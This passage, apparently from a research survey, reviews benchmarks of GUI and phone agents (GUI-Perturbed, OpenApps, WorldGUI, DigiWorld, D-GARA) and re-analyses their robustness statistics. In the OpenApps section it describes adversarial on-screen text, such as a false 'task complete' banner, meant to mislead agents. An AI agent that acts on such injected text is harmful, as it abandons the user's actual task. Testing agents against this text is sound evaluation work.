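Relational instructions lowered accuracy far more than any visual change did. On unaltered pages, accuracy was lower with relational instructions than with direct ones by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS. UI-TARS is better than its base model at finding a named target but ten points worse at finding one by position.

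Some of this gap may come from the instructions. A page can have several buttons above the word "Email", so a template that names only the nearest landmark can leave the target unclear. The reviewers were supposed to reject ambiguous instructions, but Wang and colleagues report no human score for the relational items, so it is hard to know how many a careful person would get right.

Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models do not understand spatial relations. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested this more directly with 994 paired questions. Both questions in a pair use the same screenshot and landmark, but the relation changes, for instance from "left of" to "right of", so the right answer moves from one candidate element to the other. Of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 26.5%.

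Most wrong answers were clicks that missed both candidates, which made up between 60% and 92% of clicks. Clicks that hit a candidate hit the correct one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. Only for "inside" and "hidden" relations did the models do no better than chance. When Jahin and Parvez put numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, although guessing between the marks would give 50%. The models therefore seem to understand relations such as "above" fairly well but often fail to click on an element that they can't find by its label.

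The overall scores in that study are probably too low. Every model, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored close to zero on real screenshots, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 57.4% for direct clicks by Claude Opus 4.7 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Differences in the screenshots may explain some of the gap, as may differences in how the tests resize images and convert coordinates.

The two studies also found opposite effects of direction. Wang and colleagues found higher accuracy for targets to the right of a landmark than for targets to the left. Among clicks that hit a candidate, Jahin and Parvez found 97% accuracy for "left of" and 72% for "right of". Neither pattern looks like a general property of these models.

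### Newer models

The models in GUI-Perturbed are now far behind the best available. On a GUI grounding test in *GroundingPI* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6% and GPT-6 Astra 93.2%. These averages don't show whether relational instructions are still a weakness, but UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop screenshots, has separate scores for basic and spatial instructions.

Some newer open models still show the gap. *GroundGUI* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B got 25.0% of the basic instructions right and 1.2% of the spatial ones, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 32.8% and 14.7%. But Fu and colleagues reported 73.1% and 66.1% for GPT-5.5, a gap of only seven points. Their system gives the model the positions of text and controls on the screen, lets it zoom in step by step, and has it check its proposed click before answering. This help may explain the small gap as much as the model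 does, but Fu and colleagues do not report GPT-5.5's score on UI-Vision's spatial instructions without it.

Smaller models have improved too. The 27-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reached 70.0% on UI-Vision overall. The 56-point drop between direct and relational instructions therefore applies to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and there is little reason to expect such a large drop from the strongest systems of late 2026. It is less clear whether those systems handle zoom better, because none of these tests shows the same page at two zoom levels.

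### When reasoning helps

Wang and colleagues ran every test both with and without a written chain of thought before the answer. For UI-TARS, the gap between direct and relational instructions was 63.3 points without reasoning and 48.7 points with it. Only part of this narrowing is an improvement. Reasoning helped both UI-TARS and Qwen2.5-VL with relational instructions, but it also tended to hurt performance on direct ones. In one example, the model had to click on an image labelled "Verizon". It wrote that the image was "located at the bottom" of a section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

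GTA1 did worse with reasoning in all conditions. Its training rewarded bare coordinates, and it has no reasoning format of its own, so Wang and colleagues adapted one from UI-TARS. The unfamiliar format could explain some of the decline. They do not determine whether the cause is reinforcement learning itself or the model's tendency to answer only with coordinates.

The benefit for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also seems to depend on the prompt or the task. When Jahin and Parvez asked the same model to spell out the spatial relation first, its score rose by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The model usually named the relation correctly but then gave the wrong coordinates. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in a case where the model correctly described a "Notifications" entry in the sidebar but clicked somewhere else.

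In other failures they describe, the model seems to match words in the instruction rather than find the right control. One model, asked to click the "First Name" text box, clicked the label above it. On many web forms, clicking the label also puts the cursor in the box, so some clicks that the benchmark counts as misses would not stop a real agent. Wang and colleagues do not count how often each type of failure occurred.

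### Training on varied pages

If models are fragile because they have seen each page in only one form, training on redrawn pages ought to help. Wang and colleagues tried this on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning and a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's existing weights alone and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 8, B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, so training the corrections meant learning about three million numbers, or 0.042% of the model's parameters.

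GUI-Perturbed first compared three mixes of 6,500 examples: one with restyled pages, one with zoomed pages and smaller text, and one with everything. It then expanded the full mix to about 25,000 examples and compared these redrawn pages with 25,000 ordinary examples from five existing datasets.

None of the mixes helped on average. The average hit rate on unaltered pages was 63.3% before training, 63.1% after training on any of the small mixes, and 61.4% after three passes through the 25,000 redrawn examples. Zoom remained as harmful as before, even for the model trained on zoomed pages, which lost 5.8 points on direct instructions, compared with 5.6 for the untrained model. Accuracy also fell on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test, by about six points for one group of desktop tasks.

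Wang and colleagues describe all of this as degradation, which is too strong for the smaller mixes. They report the untrained model's average as 63.0% in one place and 63.3% in another, so a change of 0.2 points means very little. The larger loss may come more from repetition than from the amount of data. A single pass through the same 25,000 examples gave 62.9%, 0.4 points below the starting score, and the ordinary examples also gave 62.9%.

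Wang and colleagues stress that they tested only small low-rank updates and do not claim that training can't fix these problems. They suspect that reinforcement learning teaches spatial relations better than supervised fine-tuning, which they think does it poorly, because GTA1 gained 31 points over UI-TARS on relational instructions. GTA1's training data came from the same five datasets as their own ordinary examples, but they did not match the two kinds of training for the amount of data or the number of trainable parameters, so the training method may not explain the whole gain.

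Park, Shim and Gong (2026) offer some support from live phone tasks in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*. They filled simulated apps with different users' content, which varied what was on the screen but not its styling. Supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten test users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then used GRPO to compare attempts at the same task on two users' phones, which raised the success rate to 64.5% and the share completed for all ten users to 27.5%.

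Their training also changed only about 15 million added parameters, so a small update isn't necessarily the obstacle. The variety of the training data seems to matter more, since doubling the number of training rounds helped when the data covered eight users but hurt when it covered two or five. Repeated passes through one dataset similarly hurt UI-TARS.

Varying the wording of instructions brought a smaller gain. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write its own instructions for a given target and then find the target from them. They tested it on 564 elements with four equivalent wordings each. The share of elements it found with at least one wording was 14.8 points higher than the share it found with all four. For the model it started from, the gap was 17.4 points. After supervised training on about 4.5 million examples followed by GRPO,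 whether the model found an element still often depended on the wording.

*VISTA* (2026) comes closest to domain randomization as roboticists use it. It uses GRPO to compare attempts on several views of the same screenshot, all containing the target, so the model earns the most reward by finding the target in every view.

### From one click to a whole task

GUI-Perturbed tests only single steps on web pages, using three closely related models. Wang and colleagues also accept some designs that no real website would use, because a failure on an odd colour scheme can still show what a model relies on. The scores are therefore more useful for diagnosing a model than for predicting how often it will fail in ordinary use.

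The effect on a longer task could be much larger or much smaller than the effect on one click. UI-TARS hit 91.0% of named targets at normal size and 84.9% at 70% zoom. If a task required ten such clicks to all be correct, and errors were independent, the success rate would fall from 39% to 19%. An agent that notices a missed click and tries again would lose less.

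## OpenApps and WorldGUI: whole tasks in altered apps and from altered starting states

Several live benchmarks, unlike GUI-Perturbed, give agents whole tasks in altered apps. Some changes affect only the styling. Others affect the text, the user's data or the starting screen, and can change the plan the agent needs as well as what it sees.

### Randomized phones

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, varies the set-up of an entire phone. It has 131 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, and 45 virtual Android devices that differ in icon position and size, wallpaper, language and device type. Thirty-five of the devices are for training agents and ten are for testing them.

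They also changed one setting at a time for an agent built on GPT-4o (the May 2024 version). Moving the icons lowered its success most, and switching the phone to French or Korean lowered it less. The agent received only a text description of the screen, so a change in how the icons looked can't explain the result. In some set-ups, the app the agent needed was no longer on the home screen, so it had to search for it. When Wikipedia was missing, it sometimes tapped the Walmart icon instead. Moving an icon to another screen is more than a scene variation because it changes the right next step.

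Lee and colleagues also trained agents to imitate human demonstrations. On one task, opening the page for adding a language, success on unfamiliar devices rose from 23% to 53% when the number of training devices increased from seven to 35.

### Six apps with editable settings

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta and two universities, makes this kind of variation easier to produce. It includes a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop. Plain-text configuration files set each app's colours, fonts, labels and data, such as calendar events. A full copy runs as one Python program in less than 10 megabytes of memory, so an ordinary computer can run many versions at once.

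A run scores 1 if the final state of the apps matches the target state exactly and 0 otherwise. An agent that adds "Buy milk" to the to-do list but also deletes a calendar event therefore fails, although a script that checked only for the new item would pass it.

The main experiment used the default version of the apps and seven altered versions. Three changed the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a font that imitates brush handwriting. The other four changed the content, with German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Each change applied to all six apps at once.

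The fifteen tasks are short, such as sending a message, emptying the shopping cart or removing a saved place from the map. Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials with seven agents, by their count. Their detailed results name six models, but GPT-4o ran both with and without the accessibility tree and was probably counted twice.

### Spread within a version and across versions

Ullrich and colleagues measure reliability by the standard deviation of the scores, which are ones and zeros. They calculate it twice, once for repeated runs in a single version of the apps and once for runs pooled from all versions.

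Suppose an agent completes a task in nine of ten runs with the light theme and one of ten with the dark theme. The standard deviation within each theme is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Half of all 20 runs succeed, so the overall standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The ratio of within-theme to overall standard deviation is 0.6, so a tester who used only one theme would underestimate the variation. If the agent had succeeded in five of ten runs with each theme, both standard deviations would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 1.

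The squares of these numbers are variances, and the overall variance of 0.25 is the sum of 0.09 from variation within a theme and 0.16 from variation between the two success rates.

For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall standard deviation was often more than twice that for a single app version. The standard deviation is hard to interpret without the success rate, because an agent that fails every time has a standard deviation of zero. The table gives each model's success rate in percent, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

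| Model | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush font | German | Long | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
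| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best-known result in OpenApps is that the success rate of Kimi-VL (also called Kimi-VL-3B in the paper) ranges from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the app. That range excludes tasks the model failed in every version. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. The ratio between best and worst is about the same either way, but the 63% figure makes the model look much more capable than it is.

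The two strongest models varied far less. With about three runs per task, chance can easily make two versions differ by several points, which could account for all of GPT-4o's variation and most of Claude's. Results for single tasks are even less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 forwarded a message in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions, but the 20% may be just one success in five runs.

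### Dark themes and German text

UI-TARS, the only model in the table that worked from screenshots alone, had the largest drop from a purely visual change, from 41% to 5% in the dark theme. The other models also received the accessibility tree, which the dark theme does not change. When Ullrich and colleagues took the tree away from GPT-4o on a smaller set of tasks, its success fell from 100% to 11% in the default version. GPT-4o's steady scores in the table are therefore weak evidence that it can read a dark screen.

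In Ullrich and colleagues' test of screen resolution, UI-TARS succeeded in the dark theme 6% of the time at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 61% at 1280 × 720. They suggest that low contrast might explain the model's failure, but the colours were the same at both resolutions, so contrast alone can't be the cause. The brush font, which many people would find harder to read than a dark theme, had no clear effect on this model.

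The content changes alter the accessibility tree as well as the app's appearance. In the German version, the correct button is the same, but the agent has to match an English request to a German label. Kimi-VL mostly could not do this, while UI-TARS did as well as in English. Misleading and adversarial descriptions don't change the correct action either, and they test whether an agent acts on text it should ignore.

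These descriptions roughly halved UI-TARS's success rate, but misleading ones raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 8% to 23%. About six of those 15 points come from a single task, opening a named app, on which its success rate rose from 6% to 100%. It's hard to see why misleading text would help, and the result is a reason not to read too much into one model's response to one version.

### Loops and invented actions

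Ullrich and colleagues also counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or short sequence. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops, compared with 0.2 for successful runs. UI-TARS averaged 1.2 loops in the default version and 2.2 in the dark theme. It also opened an irrelevant app or page 50% of the time in the dark theme, compared with 5% in the default version. Many of its failures may therefore have begun when it chose the wrong app, before it reached the control it needed.

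Invented actions are commands that don't exist or that have unusable arguments. GPT-4o produced none in the default version and 0.07 per run with adversarial text. Ullrich and colleagues describe a fivefold difference between versions for UI-TARS, but their detailed figures range from 0.71 to 2.60 per run, which is less than fourfold. UI-TARS invented the fewest actions with the dark theme, where it did worst.

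The test software may be the reason. UI-TARS's most common invalid actions included `finished()` and `wait()`, which belong to its own command format. The software had to translate that format into another one. If it failed to translate some of these commands, a model that reached the end of more tasks would also have had more actions counted as "invented".

### Newer models in DigiWorld

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports results for newer models. It introduces DigiWorld, a set of 15 Android apps with 387 task templates. DigiWorld varies the task details, app data, theme and starting screen separately. It also has an automatic check, which OpenApps lacks, that removes versions in which the task is impossible or already done.

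Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of the DigiWorld tasks in April 2026. When two versions of a task differed in only one respect, its success rates differed by an average of 19 points for task details, 17 for data, 16 for theme and 14 for starting screen. These are averages of absolute differences, so chance variation increases them. The paper estimates that, with three runs per version, the model's randomness accounts for almost all of the variation between versions of the same task. The real differences would then have a standard deviation of about five points.

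The paper also gives a good reason to vary the starting state. A script replayed the recorded clicks and keystrokes from Claude Opus 4.6's successful runs, without any input from the screen. It completed 71.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. In DigiWorld, where the recorded click positions were often wrong, the script completed 6.9%.

### WorldGUI: when the menu is already open

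People often ask for help halfway through a job, when they have already changed a setting or opened the wrong tab. WorldGUI, first released in February 2025, reproduces this situation in ten Windows and web applications, including Excel, Visual Studio Code and VLC media player. The May 2026 revision of *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 111 basic tasks and 500 altered versions of them.

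WorldGUI's tasks come from YouTube tutorials. Annotators cut each tutorial to a clip of between 30 seconds and three minutes, wrote a matching request and prepared any file the task needed. GPT-4o drafted a plan, which the annotators corrected while doing the task themselves. They then wrote "pre-actions", short scripts of clicks and keystrokes that change the starting state before the agent begins, and checked that each altered task could still be solved.

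The pre-actions change the starting state in three ways. "Add-step" versions begin somewhere unrelated, so the agent has to navigate back. In "trim-step" versions, part of the task is already complete. "Adjust-step" versions make a small change, such as selecting another tab or opening a menu, that usually requires no extra steps.

A small change in the starting state can matter. The usual plan for using a menu is to click its name and then click a command in the list. If the menu is already open, the agent should click only the command. Under the usual plan, the first click would close the menu and the second would land on whatever was underneath.

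This puts WorldGUI between scene variation and runtime anomalies. Scene variation changes how a state looks, while a pre-action changes the starting state, s₀, and with it the correct sequence of actions. Nothing interrupts the agent after it starts, however. Its first screenshot is accurate, and it has no record of earlier steps for a crash to make outdated, so it can get most of the information it needs by looking carefully at the first screen.

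Zhao and colleagues report success separately for five groups of programs. Combining those figures gives the following percentages.

| Agent | Basic tasks | Altered tasks | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with WorldGUI-Agent | 67.6 | 41.0 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Agent S2 | 45.0 | 31.8 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Four human testers | 91.9 | 83.8 | 8.1 |

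UI-TARS's success rate fell by half as many points as GPT-5.1's, but that was more than half of its original rate. The human testers also did worse on the altered tasks, so some of the drop is due to the tasks being harder, not just to poor adaptation.

The GPT-5.1 agent completed 34.1% of add-step tasks, 43.1% of adjust-step tasks and 52.1% of trim-step tasks. Add-step tasks require extra work, which might explain their low score. The trim-step result is more informative, because the agent fails more often than on the basic tasks despite having less left to do. However, the annotators may have trimmed mainly long tasks, which would have had a lower success rate to begin with.

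The agents also receive the tutorial's subtitles, which describe the usual steps from the usual starting point. The subtitles seem to help on basic tasks, but from an altered start they could lead an agent to repeat a step that is already complete, so the drop might be smaller for an agent given only the request. Zhao and colleagues tested removing the subtitles but did not report the effect separately for basic and altered tasks.

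WorldGUI also introduces its own agent, WorldGUI-Agent, which uses extra checks to handle altered starting states. The agent reviews its plan against the first screenshot, checks before each step whether the step is still necessary, and compares the screen before and after each action. With GPT-4o, it completed 43.2% of basic tasks and 22.2% of altered ones. Without the check before each step, those figures fell to 29.7% and 17.6%. That check was meant for unexpected states but helped more on the basic tasks, so it seems to improve the agent in general without making it much less sensitive to the starting state.

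### The same request on ten people's phones

A phone's content depends on its owner, even when nobody has changed a setting. In October 2026, Park and colleagues built their test around this fact. They filled ten simulated apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with content matched to the interests in each of ten fictional user profiles. Most lists contain 20 items. The apps' structure and styling stay the same.

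Each app has three task templates, such as opening a post or playing a recently played song. The target is either a common item that appears on every user's phone or a personal item from the user's content. The instruction either names the item or describes it indirectly. This makes 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in all.

Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters completed 50.0% of the tasks on average. The share of template and instruction combinations that a model completed for all ten users was only 16.7% to 25.8%. That share would also be about 50% if the user made no difference and the models behaved the same way each time.

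Park and colleagues also emphasise the gap between users, whose average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. For common items, where every user's request was identical, the gap was 6.9 points. If each of the 360 attempts per user were an independent coin toss, the best and worst of ten users would differ by about eight points through chance alone. The results suggest that a given request works on some phones and fails on others, but they don't clearly show that the agents serve some people worse overall.

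Park and colleagues divided the tasks into subgoals to find out where the models failed. The models' subgoal completion rate was about 12 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that are the same for everyone. Personalization may not be the whole cause, because picking one post out of a feed is harder than tapping a fixed tab, even if every user sees the same feed.

Comparing targets within the user-specific screens avoids most of this problem. On those screens, the models did about 14 points worse when the target was a personal item than when it was a common one. Personal items tend to sit among similar ones because the whole list reflects the same interests. The models sometimes chose the wrong item even when the instruction named the target explicitly. In one Reddit task, Qwen3-VL-30B opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one.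 In a task on the video app Bilibili, GUI-Owl-1.5 chose another video from the list although the right one was already visible.

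## D-GARA: dialogs and crashes inserted into running Android tasks

D-GARA, a live benchmark for Android phones from November 2025, interrupts the agent partway through a task by opening a dialog or closing the app. The task then continues from whatever state the agent's response leads to. OpenApps and WorldGUI, by contrast, make no further changes once the agent has started. The agent also attempts every D-GARA task without an interruption, which makes the benchmark a paired test, unlike GUI-Robust, which uses separate normal and abnormal tasks.

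### From a keyword to a dialog

D-GARA controls a real or emulated phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats until the task ends.

1. The framework takes a screenshot and saves the screen's layout as an XML file, which lists the elements on the screen and their text.
2. It checks the text against a set of rules, each with a list of keywords and a threshold.
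3. If enough of the keywords are present, it inserts an interruption. For a dialog, it starts a separate app that draws the dialog on the screen, with wording from a configuration file.
4. It takes a fresh screenshot and layout file and passes them to the agent.
5. The agent answers with an action, such as a tap. The framework carries it out and waits for the screen to settle.
6. If the agent has answered a dialog, the framework triggers the consequence of that answer.

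In one example, the agent has to find a driving route to Canton Tower in the Chinese map app Amap. A rule triggers a dialog when at least three of four labels from the navigation page ("Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine") are on the screen, which is a threshold of 0.75. The dialog asks for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the framework opens the settings, where the agent has to enable the permission before going back to the map. If the agent refuses, the framework closes Amap. Closing an advertisement, by contrast, usually returns the agent to the page it was on.

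Agents take different numbers of steps to reach the same page, so tying the interruption to the page's content makes it appear at a similar point in the task for all of them. But an agent that gets lost before reaching the page, or takes another route, never sees the interruption, even though its run was meant to include one. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the rules triggered an interruption.

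Because of the fresh screenshot in step 4, the agent always sees the dialog before acting. D-GARA therefore doesn't test what happens when a dialog opens between the screenshot and the click.

D-GARA draws its dialogs with a separate app because Android's own dialogs differ between devices and versions. The drawback is that these dialogs are imitations, so the app can show a low-battery warning on a fully charged phone.

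### Checking the screen instead of trusting "done"

Most agents can output "done" to signal that they have finished a task, but small models may fail to do so after completing one, and larger models may do so too early. Chen and colleagues therefore use a "success validator" instead, which reads the layout file after every action and checks it against a rule that describes the goal. For the task of liking a video, the rule is that the description attached to the like button must contain the word "Liked". The run counts as a success as soon as the screen satisfies the rule, and as a failure if the agent outputs "done" before then.

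This allows detours and temporary mistakes, but it also means that the agent doesn't need to know when to stop. Suppose an agent likes the video but, unsure that the tap worked, would tap again. D-GARA ends the run as a success after the first tap, whereas in real use the second tap would remove the like.

AndroidWorld can look up many results in the phone's databases, which is harder with commercial apps that keep their data on company servers. To write a rule for D-GARA, a person completes a representative task and saves the final screen. A designer then picks a stable sign of success. The same rule can work for every task of that type in the app.

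Rules based on the screen can give wrong results. For instance, if a video is already liked, the condition for success is met before the agent has done anything. People therefore review all the automatic results. Chen and colleagues instruct reviewers to accept an equivalent result reached by another route, reject a success that the validator registered too early, and repeat a run if crucial evidence is missing.

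### Tasks and types of anomaly

The benchmark contains 152 tasks in eight popular apps. Of these, 123 are in five Chinese apps: the shopping app JD.com, the social network Weibo, the video site Bilibili, Amap and the travel service Ctrip. The other 29 are in Amazon, Facebook and Google Maps. Chen and colleagues sort the interruptions into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
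| Network | Lost Wi-Fi, switch to mobile data | 65 | 42.8% |
| System resources | Low battery, overheating | 43 | 28.3% |
| User experience | Update prompts, feedback forms | 16 | 10.5% |
| App malfunction | Crashes, freezes | 14 | 9.2% |
| Permissions | Requests for access, such as to location | 14 | 9.2% |

Chen and colleagues gave network and resource problems the most weight because they consider these the most common in daily use, but cite no data on how often each type occurs.

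The categories may make the benchmark look more varied than it is. If the network and resource anomalies use the dialog templates, as the description suggests, the agent sees a notice about a lost connection while the connection still works. Up to 138 of the 152 tasks would then test how an agent handles dialogs, and only 14 would involve a crash or freeze. GUI-Robust's lost-network cases, in which the page fails to load, are closer to a real network failure.

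### Success with and without interruptions

Five models attempted the tasks, all of them from 2025 or earlier. UI-TARS-1.5-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B are built for GUI work, and the other three are general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues also introduce a measure called the Robust Success Rate (RSR), which is the share of tasks solved without an interruption that the agent also solved with one:

RSR = (tasks solved in both runs) / (tasks solved without interruption)

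| Model | Success without interruption (%) | Success with interruption (%) | Net drop (points) | RSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 68.4 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 60.5 | 8.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 53.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 | 39.5 | 11.2 | 48.1 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 39.6 |

The average net drop is 17.5 points. Chen and colleagues designed RSR to separate robustness from general ability, so it excludes tasks that the agent fails even without interruptions. By this measure, the two GUI-trained models are the least robust.

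### The counts behind RSR

The percentages can be converted to task counts because there are 152 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 122 tasks (80.26%) without interruption and 104 (68.42%) with interruption. Its RSR of 73.77% means that it solved 90 of the 122 in both runs. With interruption, it therefore failed 32 tasks that it had solved without one, and solved 14 that it had failed without one.

The next table gives the same counts for every model, with p-values from McNemar's test, which compares the losses with the gains. Chen and colleagues don't report the counts or p-values, which are calculated here from the published percentages.

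| Model | Solved without | Solved with | Solved in both | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 90 | 32 | 14 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 70 | 35 | 22 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 56 | 49 | 14 | < 0.001 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 0.04 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 36 | 55 | 5 | < 0.001 |

Interruptions clearly harmed AgentCPM-GUI and Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4o had 35 losses and 22 gains, a difference too small for the test to distinguish from chance. Interruptions may still harm GPT-4o, because one pair of runs on each of 152 tasks could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

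The gains are surprisingly large, since an interruption should rarely make a task easier. With interruptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 14 of the 30 tasks it had failed without them, and GPT-4o solved 22 of 47. Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as the model's random choices or the live content of the apps. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same problem in web agents, where two runs can have almost the same success rate but different results on many individual tasks.

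RSR mixes fragility with run-to-run randomness. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving any task, with or without an interruption. Its RSR will be about 70% even though interruptions do it no harm, because it would also fail about 30% of the time if it retried the same tasks without interruptions. Separating the two effects would require repeated runs, and Chen and colleagues report none.

The gains roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance. If an agent did two runs without interruptions, its losses and gains would be about equal on average. If interruptions only do harm, they can reduce the gains but not increase them. UI-TARS gained 23 tasks despite the interruptions, so it would probably have lost at least about 23 of its 77 in a second undisturbed run. Its expected RSR would therefore be at most about 70%, even if interruptions had no effect. The same calculation gives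 about 79% for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are rough estimates from small counts, but GPT-4o's RSR of 67% looks much better compared with a maximum of 79% than with 100%.

Repeated runs on unchanged OSWorld tasks support the same conclusion. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 25.3% of tasks in an average run but only 15.2% in all three runs. These figures imply that an RSR calculated between two of the runs would average between 60% and 80%, even though nothing interrupted the agent. For an agent built on GPT-5, which completed 57.6% of tasks per run and 45.4% in all three, it would average between 79% and 89%. A more consistent agent would therefore tend to have a higher RSR even if it handled interruptions no better.

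A second run without interruptions would provide a proper baseline. The tester could then compare the share of tasks an agent solves again when undisturbed with the share it solves again when interrupted. For D-GARA, this would take another 152 runs per model.

### Coordinates from the layout file

In the main experiment, the models used the screenshot to choose an action but took the target's coordinates from the XML layout file, which removed much of the grounding problem. Chen and colleagues also tested two of the models with screenshots alone.

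Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 80.3% to 45.3% without interruptions and from 68.4% to 41.3% with them. Interruptions therefore lowered its success rate by 4.0 points instead of 11.8, though perhaps only because it had fewer successes to lose. AgentCPM-GUI, which its developers trained to find targets on phone screens, fell from 59.9% to 56.6% without interruptions and from 27.0% to 19.7% with them.

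Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents know what to do but not where to do it. That was a fair description of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it does not fit all newer models. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short web tasks such as setting a date or filtering a table. GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots alone, much like Gemini 2.5 Flash in D-GARA. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with screenshots alone (83.8%) than with the accessibility tree (81.5%).

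### Size and GUI training

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust because they plan better, and that GUI training mainly teaches a model to perceive the screen. The results offer little support for the claim about larger models. UI-TARS-1.5-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but a lower RSR.

The ranking also depends on the measure. UI-TARS had a net drop of 11.2 points, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash and half that of Qwen2.5-VL. Its relative decline was 22%, compared with 33% for Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS ranks below Qwen2.5-VL only on RSR, and it also had the most gains, which suggests that its results vary a lot from run to run. AgentCPM-GUI did worst on all three measures, so the evidence against GUI training comes mostly from one eight-billion-parameter model.

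Later studies disagree about GUI training. *AndroidDaily* (2026), which also uses commercial phone apps, supports Chen and colleagues. In its logs, general-purpose frontier models replanned or went back after a disruption, while GUI-trained models more often continued in the wrong direction or got stuck in loops. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 42.3% of tasks, the most of any GUI-trained model, but every frontier model completed more.

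Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, reached the opposite conclusion when they studied errors that agents had made themselves. They restored AndroidWorld runs to the point just after an agent's first mistake and had other models take over. In 80 cases checked by people, the GUI-trained model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 40.0% of the tasks, compared with 28.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 27.5% for Gemini Flash 3.0.

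However, GUI-Owl also did better than the two general models when starting the same tasks from the beginning. Its success rate after a mistake was 71% of its rate from a fresh start, compared with 70% and 69% for the general models. It therefore seems to be a better phone agent overall, but not especially good at recovery. Gemini Flash 3.0 also did better with step-by-step reasoning switched off, completing 41.3%. The newer Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 53.8%, more than any of the specialised GUI models. How recent a model is may matter more than special GUI training, at least for mistakes of this kind.

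### Which interruptions do the most harm

Chen and colleagues chart RSR for each category but give few exact figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 100% on permission requests. The researchers attribute this to the models' common knowledge, but at most 14 tasks involved permission requests, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score on 14 tasks almost a quarter of the time.

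UI-TARS did noticeably better on app malfunctions than on other types of anomaly, and AgentCPM-GUI also had a peak there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GUI training. A crash may also be simpler to respond to than a dialog, because the agent has no buttons to choose between and opening an app is a familiar first step in phone tasks.

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, under a wider range of disturbances. The 24 types included scene variation as well as runtime anomalies. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 points. Changes to the display, such as larger fonts or a rotated screen, caused the largest and most consistent drops. Agents often missed a button by tapping where it would normally have been, then tapped the same place again.

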